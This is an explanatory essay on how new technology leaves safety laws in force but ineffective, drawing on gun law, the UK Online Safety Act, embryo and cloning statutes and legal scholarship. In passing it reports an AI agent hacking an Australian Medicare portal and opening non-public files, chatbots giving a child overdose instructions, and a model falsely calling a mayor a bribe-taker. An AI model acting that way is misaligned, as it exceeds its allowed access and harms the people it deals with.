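# How governments can find out when technology has made a safety law ineffective

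## How a safety law can stay in force and stop protecting people

A safety law is a statute, regulation or binding standard that exists to protect people from harm, such as gun licensing or the rules on what a website may show to children. It usually stays in force until it is repealed or amended, and its wording can stay the same for decades while the technology around it changes. Sometimes a new technology removes a condition the law depended on. The people bound by the law still comply and the regulator still checks them, but the harm happens anyway, in a way the drafters had no reason to consider. Lawyers call this a gap. The legal scholar Roger Brownsword uses the term "regulatory disconnection" for the wider problem of a rule no longer matching the technology it governs.

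Federal gun control in the United States, for example, works by regulating the sale and transfer of firearms, as Crootof and Ard (2021) explain in *Structuring Techlaw*. The Gun Control Act of 1968 requires people who manufacture or sell guns to hold a licence and use methods that let the government trace the weapons, but it does not count someone who makes a gun for personal use as a manufacturer. This exception hardly mattered for a long time, because making a working gun at home took money and skill, and buying one was easier. That is no longer true for someone with a 3D printer and a downloaded file. The Act still binds every licensed dealer, but regulating dealers now falls far short of controlling guns.

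### The parts of a safety rule

A rule like this has five parts, but its text states only four. The UK's Online Safety Act 2023 has all five, and *The Online Safety Act* (Woodhouse, 2026), a House of Commons Library briefing, describes the four stated parts.

The trigger is the fact that makes a legal duty apply. Here it is a service with links to the UK that is either a search service or a "user-to-user" service, on which people post material that others can see. Publishing pornography online is another trigger. Other laws use a product type, a method or an act of release, and some recent AI laws use the amount of computation used to train a model. The person the rule binds is the company or volunteer who provides the service. The duty is to reduce the risk of illegal activity on the service, remove illegal content when it appears, and keep harmful material away from children. The enforcer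 is Ofcom, the communications regulator, which can fine a provider or ask a court to block access to the service.

The fifth part consists of facts the law relies on but nobody needed to write down. The Act's definitions make sense if harmful material online reaches people in one of three ways: another user posts it, a search engine finds it, or a pornography site publishes it. The gun law makes sense if most people who want a gun have to get it from someone else.

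*Structural Rights in Privacy* (Surden, 2007) distinguishes two kinds of practical obstacle to unwanted acts. An explicit structural constraint is one that somebody built for the purpose, such as a fence to keep people out. A latent structural constraint is one that nobody designed, and it exists because the current state of technology makes an unwanted act too difficult to do widely. Surden's example is a closed bag. People expect its contents to stay private from onlookers, and no law has to forbid looking through the fabric from across the street as long as nobody can. Society relies on such obstacles much as it relies on law, but an obstacle can disappear because a company has brought out a cheaper product, whereas repealing a law takes a decision, usually a public one.

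### Three ways technology affects a law

In his 2001 essay *Does Technology Require New Law?*, the law professor David Friedman distinguished three ways technology can affect a legal rule. It can change the cost of breaking or enforcing the rule, or the facts that justified it. It can also change the facts that the rule's concepts take for granted, so that its categories become obsolete or even meaningless.

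Friedman uses copyright to illustrate changing costs. Cassette recorders and blank discs made copying so cheap that the law against private copying became unenforceable in practice, while search engines, which can look for a single line of text across a billion pages, made some copying easier to catch. A current case involves AI and child sexual abuse material. Platforms in the UK already had to assess the risk of such material appearing on their services and to act against it. Ofcom's *Platforms must take stronger action to combat child sexual abuse material online* (November 2026) set out tougher requirements, and Telecompaper's *Ofcom announces stronger online safety rules to protect children* attributes the change to the material's growing prevalence, which AI has enabled. The law's definitions still covered the material, since English law treats an artificial image of this kind as it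 treats a photograph, and the platforms' duties applied to both. But the quantity had grown, and safeguards that a platform chose for one volume of material may not cope with a larger one.

Friedman gives an example of a change in the facts behind a rule. Before 1891, British authors had no copyright in the United States, yet some earned more there than at home. Printers set type by hand, so the authorised publisher had a long head start and could respond to a pirate with a "fighting edition" priced too low for the pirate to recover the cost of typesetting. Photographic methods later let pirates copy the finished pages without setting type. The law had not changed, but leaving those authors without protection now caused harm that it had not caused before.

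Privacy rules that stop applying once names are removed from a record are in a similar position. They make sense if restoring the names takes slow, skilled work. Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) tested whether it still does in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*. They took 338 users of the discussion site Hacker News who had linked to their own LinkedIn pages, used a language model to remove direct identifiers, and gave an AI agent with web search a description of each user based on what they had written. The agent correctly identified 226 of them and misidentified 25, at a cost of $1 to $4 a profile. The researchers acknowledge that these were easy targets, since people who link to their LinkedIn pages are not hiding their identity. A harder test used interviews with scientists that the AI company Anthropic had published after partly redacting them. The agent appears to have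 identified nine of the 33 scientists who had talked about their past research, though the researchers had to judge these matches by hand.

The agent worked from clues that a good investigator would also have spotted, but at a lower price. That lower price undermines the reason for the exemption, so the case also belongs under Friedman's changing costs. Surden used nearly the same example in 2007, writing that society often depended on the cost of searching and combining information to protect anonymity. How much protection a statute has lost depends on its test for anonymity. A test based on what someone could reasonably do with present tools grows stricter as the tools improve, while a fixed list of details to delete does not change.

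Friedman's clearest example of a concept that takes a fact for granted comes from family law. For most of history, a woman who gave birth to a child was certainly its mother, and legal rules reflected that. Once doctors could implant one woman's fertilised egg in another, "mother" could mean either woman. In 1993 the Supreme Court of California had to choose between two such women, and it chose the one who had intended to bring about the birth and raise the child.

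The Online Safety Act had the same problem with chatbots. According to Ofcom's *AI chatbots and online regulation* (2025), the Act does not cover a chatbot that lets people interact only with the chatbot itself, does not search multiple websites or databases when it answers, and cannot generate pornography. Such a chatbot can still give a child instructions for self-harm. The Act's definitions did not cover those instructions because they come neither from another user nor from a search. In March 2026, two ministers conceded in *Letter from Lord Hanson and Baroness Levitt to Lord Davies* (2026) that AI services which draw only on their own underlying model, and have no means of sharing content, "remain unregulated" under the Act. They proposed a power to bring such services under the Act by regulation. The Bill containing that power became law on 29 April 2026, according to the UK Government's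 *Crime and Policing Act 2026* page, and Smith's *Can the Online Safety Act be fixed?* (2026) confirms that the Online Safety Act now contains powers of this kind for illegal AI-generated content. Such definitions affect many people. Ofcom reports that eight in 10 UK children now use AI chatbots (*Eight in 10 UK children now using AI chatbots*, 2026), though the Act does cover some of those chatbots.

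Many offences require that the accused meant to do the act, or at least knew of the risk. This assumes that the act and the state of mind belong to the same person. In September 2026 the Australian government revealed that an agent belonging to the AI company OpenAI had hacked its Medicare Statistics Portal in June. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reports that the agent reached non-public files as well as public ones. A prosecutor could ask what a human intruder meant to do by opening those files, but here a program opened them, and the people who built or ran it may have intended something else. Friedman saw a related problem in 2001, when human-level AI was still a thought experiment. Law assumes that a person has one well-defined identity, but a program can have many identical copies, and it is hard to say which of them is guilty. The Medicare incident does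 not by itself establish a gap in the criminal law. Depending on its wording, an offence may accept recklessness in place of intent, or may hold a company responsible for what its systems do.

### Gap, breach and weak enforcement

When people say that a law has failed, they may mean that someone broke it, that no one enforced it, or that it did not apply. These problems need different remedies. If there are too few inspectors, hiring more is faster than passing a new statute, but more inspectors will not help if they have no rule to apply.

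In January 2026, the misuse of one AI model involved both a possible breach of the law and a gap in it. People were using Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, to make sexual deepfakes of real people, including children. Grok had an account on the social network X and was also available as a separate service. On 12 January, Ofcom (2026) opened a formal investigation into whether X had breached existing duties by not doing enough to assess the risk of these images spreading on its platform and to take them down. The gap concerned the standalone Grok service, where Ofcom said it could not investigate the creation of illegal images. It could examine only whether xAI had proper age checks for pornographic content.

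Some laws did apply to the standalone service, so the gap was narrower than the headlines suggested. Sharing such an image without consent was already an offence, and creating or requesting one also became unlawful on 6 February 2026. The Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces data protection law, opened its own investigation into both companies. But the Online Safety Act did not require the service's provider to prevent illegal images, and Ofcom could not impose that duty itself.

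The Act's own supporters complain most often about weak enforcement. Smith reports that they call the Act a paper tiger and say Ofcom is too cautious, reads the Act too narrowly or has too few powers. Ofcom replies that it must consult, gather evidence and hear from the firms before it acts. In the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee's *Uncorrected oral evidence* (2026), the chair cited an Ofcom report that found no significant change in children's exposure to harmful content nine months after the children's duties took effect. Measuring harm in this way can show that a law is not working without showing why. The cause here could be slow compliance, timid enforcement, a badly chosen duty, or children moving to services outside the Act.

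Crootof and Ard classify these problems somewhat differently. They distinguish uncertainty over whether a law applies from underinclusion, where the law clearly covers too little to achieve its purpose. They count weak enforcement as underinclusion when a technology has made offenders harder to catch, and give encrypted messaging as an example. Chatbots raised the first problem and then the second. In April 2025 it was still unclear, at least publicly, whether they could trigger the Act's illegal-content duties. The Star's *Regulation of AI chatbots is muddled and confused, UK charity warns* (2025) quotes a complaint that Ofcom had repeatedly declined to say. By December Ofcom had published its answer, which made clear that the Act did not cover chatbots well enough.

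A harm that no law ever addressed is a different case. If someone sells a device that sees into closed bags, no old rule has lost its effect, because there never was one. Surden would say that the public has still lost a protection, since the difficulty of seeing into a bag kept its contents private, as a law might have. An official who reviews existing laws to see which have stopped working may find the gun law and the chatbot definitions, but will miss the bag device.

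### Why a gap is hard to see from inside

Regulators learn mostly from those they regulate and from people who complain about them, and neither source reveals much about a gap in the law. The provider of a chatbot outside the Online Safety Act breaks none of its rules, so there is no investigation, fine or judgment for anyone to read. Users can complain to Ofcom about harmful content. Ofcom does not resolve individual complaints but, Woodhouse explains, uses them to help assess whether regulated services are doing enough. A parent's complaint about an unregulated chatbot has no obvious place in that assessment. The provider also does not owe Ofcom the risk assessments that regulated services must make. The power that ministers proposed in March 2026 expressly allowed for new information-gathering functions over the services it would bring into regulation.

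The figures a regulator does collect can also look good when a rule is failing. Crootof and Ard point out that firms may widely comply with a rule that does not cover the conduct that matters, and that regulation gives firms a reason to move towards whatever it leaves out. They use the legal scholar Dan Burk's term "perverse innovation" for products that follow the letter of a rule but defeat its purpose, and such products will pass inspection.

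Drafters are also badly placed to notice when a law stops working, because the facts they relied on seemed too obvious to state. Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* records a peer thanking Baroness Kidron for raising a problem with chatbots that he had missed, and that he feared the regulator might have missed too, even though peers had spent many hours refining the Online Safety Act. He described evidence from a campaign group that had opened a ChatGPT account posing as a 13-year-old. Within 40 minutes, the chatbot had listed pills for an overdose. Under Ofcom's test, whether the Act covered that conversation would depend partly on whether the chatbot was searching the web at the time, which a child could hardly be expected to know.

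Ofcom published the limits of the Act in December 2025, some weeks before the Grok images spread, but by then it was already citing reports of chatbots that had encouraged people to take their own lives. This fits a pattern Surden described in 2007, in which interests that only a practical obstacle protects tend to enter public debate after they have already eroded. He advised looking for these interests before the technology that weakens the obstacle has spread, and asking what right society would have written into law if the obstacle had never been there.

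A government has thousands of rules, and new technologies that could make some of them ineffective keep appearing. Someone has to look for these gaps, and there are three different views on where they are and who should look.

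## The view that law loses touch with technology and needs a standing watch

On one view, any statute can develop gaps, because legislators write each rule for the technology of their own day and then move on to other work. A government that waits for an accident or a lawsuit will find these gaps late, so someone should have the permanent job of comparing laws with what technology can do. Roger Brownsword describes how law becomes disconnected from technology, and the Australian legal scholar Lyria Bennett Moses offers a method for finding where this has happened.

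### Getting connected and staying connected

Brownsword divides the problem in two. A government first has to get connected, by deciding when and how to deal with a technology whose risks it may not yet understand. It then has to stay connected, by keeping the law matched to the technology and its uses as they change. Brownsword, in *The Regulation of New Technologies in Professional Service Sectors*, explains why even careful drafters find the second task hard. People expect a law that carries penalties to be clear and precise, so legislators describe the technology as accurately as they can. But the more closely their description fits the current technology, the sooner it goes out of date. They could use vaguer terms or let a minister update the rule, but Brownsword and Goodwin (2012), in *Regulatory connection II*, point out that a flexible law makes it harder for people to know what the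 law requires.

In his 2008 book *Rights, Regulation and the Technological Revolution*, Brownsword distinguishes descriptive from normative disconnection. In a descriptive disconnection, the law's words no longer describe the technology or how people use it. In a normative disconnection, the technology raises a question of values that lawmakers never settled, or upsets a compromise they had reached, even if the words still fit. A court can often repair a descriptive disconnection by asking what the law was for. That does not work for a normative one, because the law's original purpose does not settle the question. Someone with the authority to choose, usually a parliament, has to decide it.

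Leaving a mismatch open sometimes serves the aims of regulation better than closing it would, and Brownsword calls such a disconnection productive. A regulator who waits may learn the risks before writing rules about them. Brownsword allows that countries such as the UK may deserve praise for not rushing to regulate blockchain and virtual currencies, though he warns that their delay could have drawbacks. Other mismatches do little harm because other laws still apply. Brownsword and Goodwin (2012), in *Regulatory connection I*, think it is an exaggeration to speak of a "regulatory void" around a technology that has no rules of its own. General safety requirements probably cover part of it, and anyone it injures may be able to rely on product liability or the doctrine of informed consent. So whoever keeps the watch has to judge whether a mismatch matters as well as notice it.

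### Cloning and the legal meaning of "embryo"

The UK's Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 1990 made it an offence to create, keep or use a human embryo outside the body without a licence from a new regulator, the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority. Section 1(1) defined an embryo as "a live human embryo where fertilisation is complete", and treated fertilisation as complete once a two-cell zygote appeared. The wording gave no cause for concern in 1990, because every known human embryo had begun with an egg and a sperm.

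In 1997 scientists announced the birth of Dolly the sheep. They had removed the nucleus from a sheep's egg and fused the egg with a cell from another sheep's mammary gland. This technique, cell nuclear replacement, involves no fertilisation. If someone used it on human cells, the product might grow as an embryo does, but it was doubtful whether it would count as one under the Act.

Officials did not share this doubt. Pattinson and Kind (2017), in *Using a moot to develop students' understanding of human cloning*, recount that the Authority soon declared that the technique needed a licence and that it would issue none for treatment. In a 2000 report on stem cell research, the Chief Medical Officer, Sir Liam Donaldson, assumed that the Act covered cloning, and the government did the same in its response. Bruno Quintavalle challenged this assumption in court on behalf of the Pro-Life Alliance,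 a pressure group opposed to cloning and to the destructive use of embryos. The group wanted a declaration that the Act did *not* cover cloned embryos, hoping that Parliament would then have to ban cloning altogether. It therefore had a motive to look for a gap in the Act, whereas the regulator had already announced that the Act applied.

On 15 November 2001, Mr Justice Crane ruled for the Alliance because an embryo made without fertilisation could not be one "where fertilisation is complete". The Alliance had also argued that if the Act did cover cloned embryos, it prohibited making them, because section 3(3)(d) banned replacing the nucleus of a cell of an embryo. This argument failed because cell nuclear replacement removes the nucleus of an unfertilised egg, which is not an embryo. The drafters had evidently thought about moving nuclei between cells but had not foreseen its use with unfertilised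 eggs.

The Authority had planned to stop reproductive cloning by refusing to license it, but after the judgment nobody needed a licence, according to the Department of Health's official notes, *Human Reproductive Cloning Act 2001* (2001). spiked's *Phoney debate about cloning* (2001) describes the alarm that followed, including talk that the Italian doctor Severino Antinori would cross the Channel to implant cloned embryos in British women. The government introduced a Bill in the House of Lords on 21 November. The Lords passed it in one day, on 26 November, and the Commons did the same on 29 November. It became law on 4 December, 19 days after the judgment. The government had already promised a statutory ban, which helped it act quickly.

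The *Human Reproductive Cloning Act 2001* created a single offence, punishable by up to ten years in prison, of placing in a woman a human embryo "created otherwise than by fertilisation". It did not cover cloned embryos that stayed in the laboratory. For about nine weeks after the High Court's ruling, a scientist could have made a cloned embryo for research without a licence.

The appeal courts ended that period without any change to the Act's wording. In *Regina (Quintavalle) v Secretary of State for Health*, on 18 January 2002, the Court of Appeal held that Parliament had meant to control the creation and use of embryos strictly. It was willing to accept a "strained" reading of a statute if the words could bear it and Parliament's intention plainly required it. The House of Lords agreed in *Regina v Secretary of State for Health ex parte Quintavalle*, on 13 March 2003, reading "where fertilisation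 is complete" as fixing when the Act begins to protect an embryo, not which embryos it protects. Lord Steyn added that courts should generally treat statutes as "always speaking", and so apply them to present-day conditions.

Whether the judges interpreted the Act or rewrote it is disputed. Kelly (2024) argues in *Applying Laws Across Time* that the Act's words did not cover cloned embryos, but that the appeal courts ruled that the Act applied to them anyway. Kelly compares this reasoning to the way a sensible host treats the old advice to serve red wine at room temperature. The advice dates from when rooms were about 15 or 16°C, so following it literally in a modern British house makes the wine too warm. A sensible host acts as if the advice had specified the older temperature. Judges who treat a statute this way may get a better result, but Kelly thinks they can also conflict with the principle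 that Parliament makes the law.

Progress Educational Trust's *Interpreting the House of Lords decision on cloning* reports that scientists and legislators were hugely relieved by the Lords' decision. In *Shoddy judgement from law lords*, published by the same charity, a critic objected that the judges had approved far more than cloning. Their reading would also cover embryos made from two sperm, from two eggs, or from one unfertilised egg. In Brownsword's terms, the courts had repaired a descriptive disconnection, and the critic was complaining that they had let a normative one pass at the same time, since Parliament had never debated whether anyone should make such embryos. The Alliance had wanted a total ban, but its lawsuit left it worse off than if it had not sued, because the highest court had now ruled that the Authority could license cloning for research.

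In 2008 Parliament replaced the emergency Act of 2001, which had banned one category of embryo, with provisions that let a clinic place only a "permitted embryo" in a woman. A permitted embryo is made from an egg and a sperm, with no alteration to its DNA. The provisions also let ministers extend the definition to embryos treated to prevent mitochondrial disease, which a mother can pass to her children through DNA outside the nucleus. In 2015 the UK became the first country to allow that treatment.

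The statute has since lost touch with technology again. Scientists can now grow structures from stem cells that resemble embryos. The statute bans placing in a woman "an embryo other than a permitted embryo", but *Regulating embryo models in the UK* points out that if, as lawyers currently assume, these models are not embryos, placing one in a woman would be lawful. No responsible clinician would try this, given the danger to the woman, so the gap may do no harm for years. According to the Nuffield Council on Bioethics' *Regulate to innovate*, laboratory-made eggs and sperm and the new ability to grow embryos past the legal limit of 14 days also strain the 1990 Act.

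### Why better drafting is not enough

One reply is that the drafters of 1990 should have described the outcome they feared and left out the method. Spain had done this in a law that predated Dolly. The law, quoted in *Variations and voids*, banned cloning "in any of the variants" and any other procedure that could produce several identical human beings, so it clearly covered the new technique. Lawyers call a law technology-neutral when it addresses a harm or an outcome whatever tool causes it.

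In *Recurring Dilemmas*, Bennett Moses (2007) accepts that such drafting helps but denies that it can make a law future-proof. Suppose a government requires every new car to have ABS brakes. The rule excludes other brakes that work as well, so the government rewrites it to require that a car can stop within a set distance on a wet road. Then someone builds a car with poor brakes that bounces harmlessly off whatever it hits. The car achieves the rule's purpose but fails the braking test. The government can keep making the goal more general until it arrives at a duty on everyone to "act so as to preserve human life". New inventions would not make that duty out of date, but a car manufacturer could not work out from it what to build.

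A rule that is specific enough to follow has to require something more concrete than its real purpose, and it relies on facts about the world to connect the two. Some laws can stay closer to their purpose than others. Bennett Moses thinks the rules against accumulating market power, for example, will probably treat unforeseen technologies fairly. But most safety rules tell people how to build or license something, and she concludes that somebody has to keep checking these rules.

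### Four legal problems and how to recognise them

Bennett Moses sorts the legal problems that follow a new technology into four kinds and gives a procedure for finding them. The reviewer lists the new things, activities and relationships that the technology makes possible, and what it has replaced. They also list the existing rules and, as far as they can tell, the purpose of each. Then they compare the lists.

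A new activity needs its own rules if the government, given its values, would want to ban, restrict or encourage it and no existing law does so. Railways, for example, endangered workers and the towns they ran through, so governments had to write a law for vehicles on fixed tracks, which nobody had needed before.

Uncertainty over whether a law applies has a different test, which is whether there are strong arguments for more than one answer once everybody knows the facts. Chatbots caused this kind of uncertainty until Ofcom published its reading of the Online Safety Act. When a divorcing couple in Tennessee fought over their frozen embryos, no lawyer could have predicted the outcome. The trial judge treated the embryos as children and gave custody to the wife. An appeal court then gave the couple joint control. Finally, the state's Supreme Court decided that embryos were neither persons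 nor property, and weighed the interests of the two parties.

A clear rule may also cover too little or too much. It covers too little if including the new conduct would better serve the rule's purpose, and too much if it includes conduct that has no bearing on that purpose. Bennett Moses gives an early example from workplace safety. In the 1840s, American courts made railway workers bear the risk of injury at work, partly because the courts reasoned that workers were best placed to prevent accidents. That reasoning no longer held after the invention of air brakes and automatic couplers, which only the company could install. Companies that did not pay for injuries had little reason to install them, and only 16,287 of the 94,787 new freight cars in the United States in 1890 had train brakes. In 1893 Congress required the equipment and barred employers who went without it from using the defence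 that workers bore the risk.

The last problem is obsolescence. A rule is obsolete if it depended on something that technology has since replaced, or on the absence of something that is now available. She describes three forms of obsolescence. In two of them, the rule has lost its justification or become too costly to enforce, which match changes that David Friedman had identified. In the third, people stop doing what the rule regulates and do something equivalent instead. For example, the US Audio Home Recording Act of 1992 was meant to ensure that copyright owners were paid for digital copying, which then involved digital tapes. The Act still works for digital tape recorders, but people soon began copying music with personal computers, which it did not cover.

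The same case can fit more than one of these categories. Mr Justice Crane treated the embryo definition as a clear rule that did not reach far enough. The House of Lords' ruling implies that the Act had always covered cloned embryos, so the only problem had been uncertainty. An official running the procedure in 1997 would not have needed to know which court was right. Asking whether section 1(1) applied to an embryo made without fertilisation would have been enough to put the question on a list, four years before a judge answered it.

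That check would have taken little effort because someone was already looking at the right statute. Bennett Moses admits that performing the whole procedure rigorously for every rule in a country "might take a professional life-time". She expects experience to narrow the search, so that a lawyer studying genetic testing can skip the law on securities. Experience helps less with a technology used in every field. People will also disagree about what a rule is for, and so about whether it has failed.

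### When to look

Gary Marchant, a law professor at Arizona State University, is closely associated with the claim that technology changes faster than law can follow, known as the pacing problem. In *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight*, a 2011 book he edited, he divides the problem into two parts. Legislators write rules as if technology stood still, and the institutions that could revise those rules (legislatures, agencies and courts) have become slower. The internet activist John Perry Barlow, whom Brownsword and Goodwin quote, wrote that law adapts at a pace "second only to geology".

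If Marchant is right, a rule starts to go out of date the day it passes, and officials should review it on a timetable whether or not anyone has complained. For nanotechnology in food, a House of Lords committee recommended that the Food Standards Agency review the suitability of the legislation every three years, in addition to following the science. Brownsword and Goodwin admire the committee's awareness of the problem but wonder whether there is a better way. Ideally, they would have regulation evolve along with the technology. A timetable can leave a gap in the law open for most of the time between reviews. Reviews of the 1990 Act every three years would have fallen in 1993, 1996 and 1999. Only the last would have come after Dolly, and it would have helped only if the reviewers had reread the definition instead of sharing the assumption that it covered cloning.

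David Collingridge, a British writer on technology policy, described a different difficulty in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, a government can still change how it develops but does not know what harm it will do. By the time the harm is plain, people depend on the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive. Brownsword's example is the internet, whose risks governments came to understand only after people widely relied on it. Collingridge wanted governments to favour technologies and policies that they could reverse if those turned out to be wrong, rather than try to forecast better.

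Looking early can still be worthwhile, because the dilemma concerns a technology's effects, and officials can find many legal mismatches without knowing those. In 1997 nobody could say whether human cloning would ever be safe or whether anyone would want it, but a reader could see the trouble with section 1(1) just by knowing that the technique used no sperm. Officials can therefore look for mismatched definitions as soon as they know how a technology works, and decide later what to do about them. In *Why Have a Theory of Law and Technological Change?*, Bennett Moses (2007) takes a similar view. She thinks her four categories can help to set an agenda for law reform early in a technology's life, but she warns that legislating early may be unwise, because legislatures are slow to correct themselves as the technology keeps changing. She also cites work by the legal scholar Gaia Bernstein suggesting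 that certain signs of a technology's spread make action more urgent.

An early reading of a statute will miss gaps that open only when technology makes something easier. The American exception for people who make their own guns would have looked harmless until home manufacture became easy. To catch such a gap, someone has to write down the fact the law relies on, in this case that guns are hard to make, and check later whether it is still true.

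### Who should keep the watch

Brownsword complains that the UK has no standard procedure for deciding who takes the first look at a new technology, or when, or how. The Royal Society or another academy has sometimes done it, as have the Nuffield Council on Bioethics and parliamentary committees. The government set up and later closed a Human Genetics Commission, but never created an equivalent for the internet. In 2018 it asked a new Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation to identify steps to help law and regulation "keep pace" with AI. Brownsword sees some merit in involving several bodies, but he thinks the arrangement wastes experience because each one starts afresh. *Law Disrupted, Law Re-Imagined, Law Re-Invented* (Brownsword 2019) calls for a reshaping of legal and regulatory institutions more generally.

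Bennett Moses would give part of the work to existing bodies. A legislature can set a broad goal and leave the details to an agency with technical experts, which can usually update rules faster than the legislature can. But an agency has little power to settle doubts about its own remit. When the Authority declared that cloning needed a licence, a judge disagreed. Courts can interpret statutes according to their purpose, but only once someone sues, and only as far as the wording allows. Bennett Moses (2003), in *Adapting the Law to Technological Change*, gives the example of a fertility law in the Australian state of Victoria that regulated the transfer of an embryo "to the body of a woman". If doctors could grow an embryo in an artificial womb, the whole Act would fail to apply, because a judge could hardly hold that a machine was a woman's body.

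That leaves gaps that no agency can close and no litigant has raised. Bennett Moses looks to law reform bodies, which study the law and recommend changes to it, to deal with these gaps. She observes that parliaments usually act only when an event or an interest group pushes them, while a law reform commission can start on a problem unprompted. Australia's commissions have spent a good deal of their time on science and technology. But their proposals account for only a small share of the Bills that parliaments consider, and she does not claim to know which type of body would do the job best.

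The US Congress had an Office of Technology Assessment from 1972 until it stopped funding the office in 1995. A technology assessment office employs people who understand a technology and can explain its likely effects to legislators, whereas a law reform commission employs people who know the statutes. Bennett Moses's procedure needs a list from each.

Marchant and the ethicist Wendell Wallach have proposed a third kind of body, the governance coordinating committee. Each committee would follow one field, such as AI or synthetic biology. It would track what agencies, companies and campaign groups were doing about the field's risks, point out gaps and overlaps, and press whoever was best placed to deal with them. Because it would make no rules, it could start work without waiting for a legislature to settle its powers, but it would have to rely on persuasion. Scanning bodies have had mixed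 results in practice.

### What "keeping up" means

Bennett Moses has also made one of the sharper criticisms of the view she helped to build. She wrote in 2003 that people constantly say law cannot keep up with technology but hardly ever define what keeping up would involve. The image of a race, in which someone could measure how far law is behind technology, fits poorly because all conduct is already subject to law, including conduct with new tools. It is murder to kill someone with a newly invented device, and drivers of the latest cars have to obey the old rules of the road. A Massachusetts court had little trouble deciding that a name typed at the end of an email could be a signature, because earlier courts had accepted typed names on telegrams. She concludes that the legal problems technology causes are "relatively rare and quite specific".

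She replaces the idea of a race with a definition of the law's rate of adaptation, which is the rate at which lawmakers, including judges, resolve certain problems caused by new conduct. Such conduct may make a rule unclear, badly aimed or pointless, or may raise a legitimate concern that no rule addresses. On this definition, a country could have many new technologies but very little need to adapt its law, and a statute could go unamended for fifty years without falling behind.

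This weakens Barlow's comparison with geology, because he compares the speed of invention with the speed of legislation without considering how many inventions needed a law. Marchant's version is stronger because he makes a claim about institutions that researchers can test by measuring how long particular legal repairs took. The cloning case alone does not show whether the legislature is slow or fast. Officials relied for more than four years on an assumption that a judge then rejected, but Parliament passed a partial remedy in less than three weeks.

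Her definition still requires some judgement, because people have to agree that a rule is badly aimed before they can measure how long it took to correct. The Pro-Life Alliance and the scientists who wanted to clone embryos for research would have disagreed in 2001 about whether the rule was badly aimed, and so about whether the law had caught up in 2003. But anyone who uses her definition to say that the law has fallen behind must name the rule, its purpose and the new conduct that defeats it.

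## The view that general law mostly holds and a gap must be proved first

Some writers require stronger proof than Bennett Moses does that the law has fallen behind. They think general rules against carelessness, fraud and theft already apply to almost everything people do with a new tool, and that a government should rely on those rules until someone proves they leave a gap.

### The law of the horse

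Frank Easterbrook, a US federal judge, gave an early version of this argument in *Cyberspace and the Law of the Horse* (1996), a talk on internet law. A dean of the University of Chicago's law school had been proud that the school offered no course on "the law of the horse". Many cases involve horses, but a student who read every case about horse kicks would learn less about the law of injuries than one who studied injuries of all sorts. Easterbrook thought the same was true of computer networks, and that lawyers should develop a sound law of intellectual property and then apply it online.

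He also doubted that lawmakers knew enough to attempt more. He expected his own knowledge of computers to be out of date within five years, and he called his predictions worthless. Courts still disagreed about when a researcher could photocopy a journal article, even though photocopiers were a familiar technology. But he favoured some changes, such as clearer copyright rules and property rights in internet domain names, because they would help people strike their own bargains. Lawrence Lessig, in his reply *The Law of the Horse* (1999), summed up the judge's message to internet lawyers as "Go home". Lessig thought these lawyers could learn something general about regulation from the internet, but only by working through the specifics.

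Easterbrook wrote that when copying gets cheaper, more people may break the law and the government may need more prosecutors, but "movement along a cost continuum does not call for change in legal substance". This is plausible for copyright law, which already forbids the copying, but it fails for the American exception for home-made guns. Making these guns has become cheaper but is still legal, so extra prosecutors could not charge people for it.

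### Elevators, chatbots and the case against special statutes

In *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), the law professor Gregory Dickinson extends the argument to AI. He describes a cycle in which people marvel at a new technology, then fear it, then legislate. The Catholic Church called printing a "divine art" before it drew up a list of forbidden books. In 1954, after a psychiatrist blamed comics for juvenile crime, American comic-book publishers adopted a strict code to avoid government regulation. Both sets of rules restricted what people could read, so they are weak evidence about rules meant to prevent physical injury.

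Elevators are a better test. Elisha Otis demonstrated a safety brake in New York in 1854, but people remained so nervous that the first department store to install a passenger elevator had to remove it. Courts dealt with accidents under the existing rule that owners must take reasonable care. Legislatures then added their own rules. Many states barred anyone under eighteen from operating an elevator that travelled faster than 200 feet a minute (a little over two miles an hour). Minnesota required licensed operators, but only in cities of more than 50,000 people, and Dickinson suspects that this pleased the operators' union.

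Other statutes of the time required safety clutches and automatic doors, but Dickinson does not compare accidents before and after them. Two lawsuits in his footnotes show how little the general law helped injured people. In New York in 1880, a man who had fallen down an elevator shaft lost his case because no evidence showed how the door had come to be open. An automatic door might have prevented his fall. In Wisconsin in 1895, a court dismissed a claim against an elevator manufacturer because the injured person had no contract with the company. Similarly, the general law had given railway companies little reason to install the brakes that Congress required in 1893.

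General law works better for some harms from AI. ChatGPT falsely stated that Brian Hood, an Australian mayor, had been imprisoned for bribery. No person wrote that sentence, but Dickinson points out that defamation law has never required a human author. In a 1983 Georgia case, a telephone directory had changed a repair shop's slogan from "Get it in gear" to "Get it in rear", and the phone company could be liable for the misprint. An AI company can likewise be liable if it designed its chatbot badly, or if it learned of a falsehood and kept publishing it. General law also covers online shops that display fake countdown timers, because American consumer law already prohibits deceptive practices of every kind.

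Dickinson also argues that special statutes do harm, because large companies help to write them and can best afford to comply. Mississippi now requires social media platforms to verify their users' ages, and the small network Bluesky responded by leaving the state. He adds that such statutes work less well as technology changes. Congress passed the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act in 1986 to stop hackers from breaking into sensitive computers, and ten years later extended it to practically any machine on the internet. The Act prohibits people from exceeding their "authorized access", so an employee who checked personal email at work, against company policy, was arguably committing a crime. The Supreme Court did not reject that reading until 2021, when it ruled for a police officer who had looked up a licence plate for private reasons.

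This last example partly undermines his case. The Act went wrong because its wording was general enough to cover ordinary office activity, and the courts, which he would trust to adapt the law, took 25 years to settle what it meant.

### The Productivity Commission's procedure

Australia's Productivity Commission, which advises the government on economic policy, holds a more moderate version of this view. In *Harnessing data and digital technology* (2025), it recommends that the agency or regulator that knows a field carry out a gap analysis, comparing the risks of AI in that field with existing law.

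Suppose an agency is reviewing the use of AI in hiring. It first establishes how employers use AI to choose between applicants, or soon will. It then asks how much this adds to the existing risk of serious harm. Human recruiters also discriminate, so the agency has to compare the software with them rather than with a perfectly fair process. Next it works out who can influence the risk, such as the software's maker and the employer who buys it. It turns to the law last, checking whether an existing rule covers the risk and whether clearer guidance or better enforcement would be enough.

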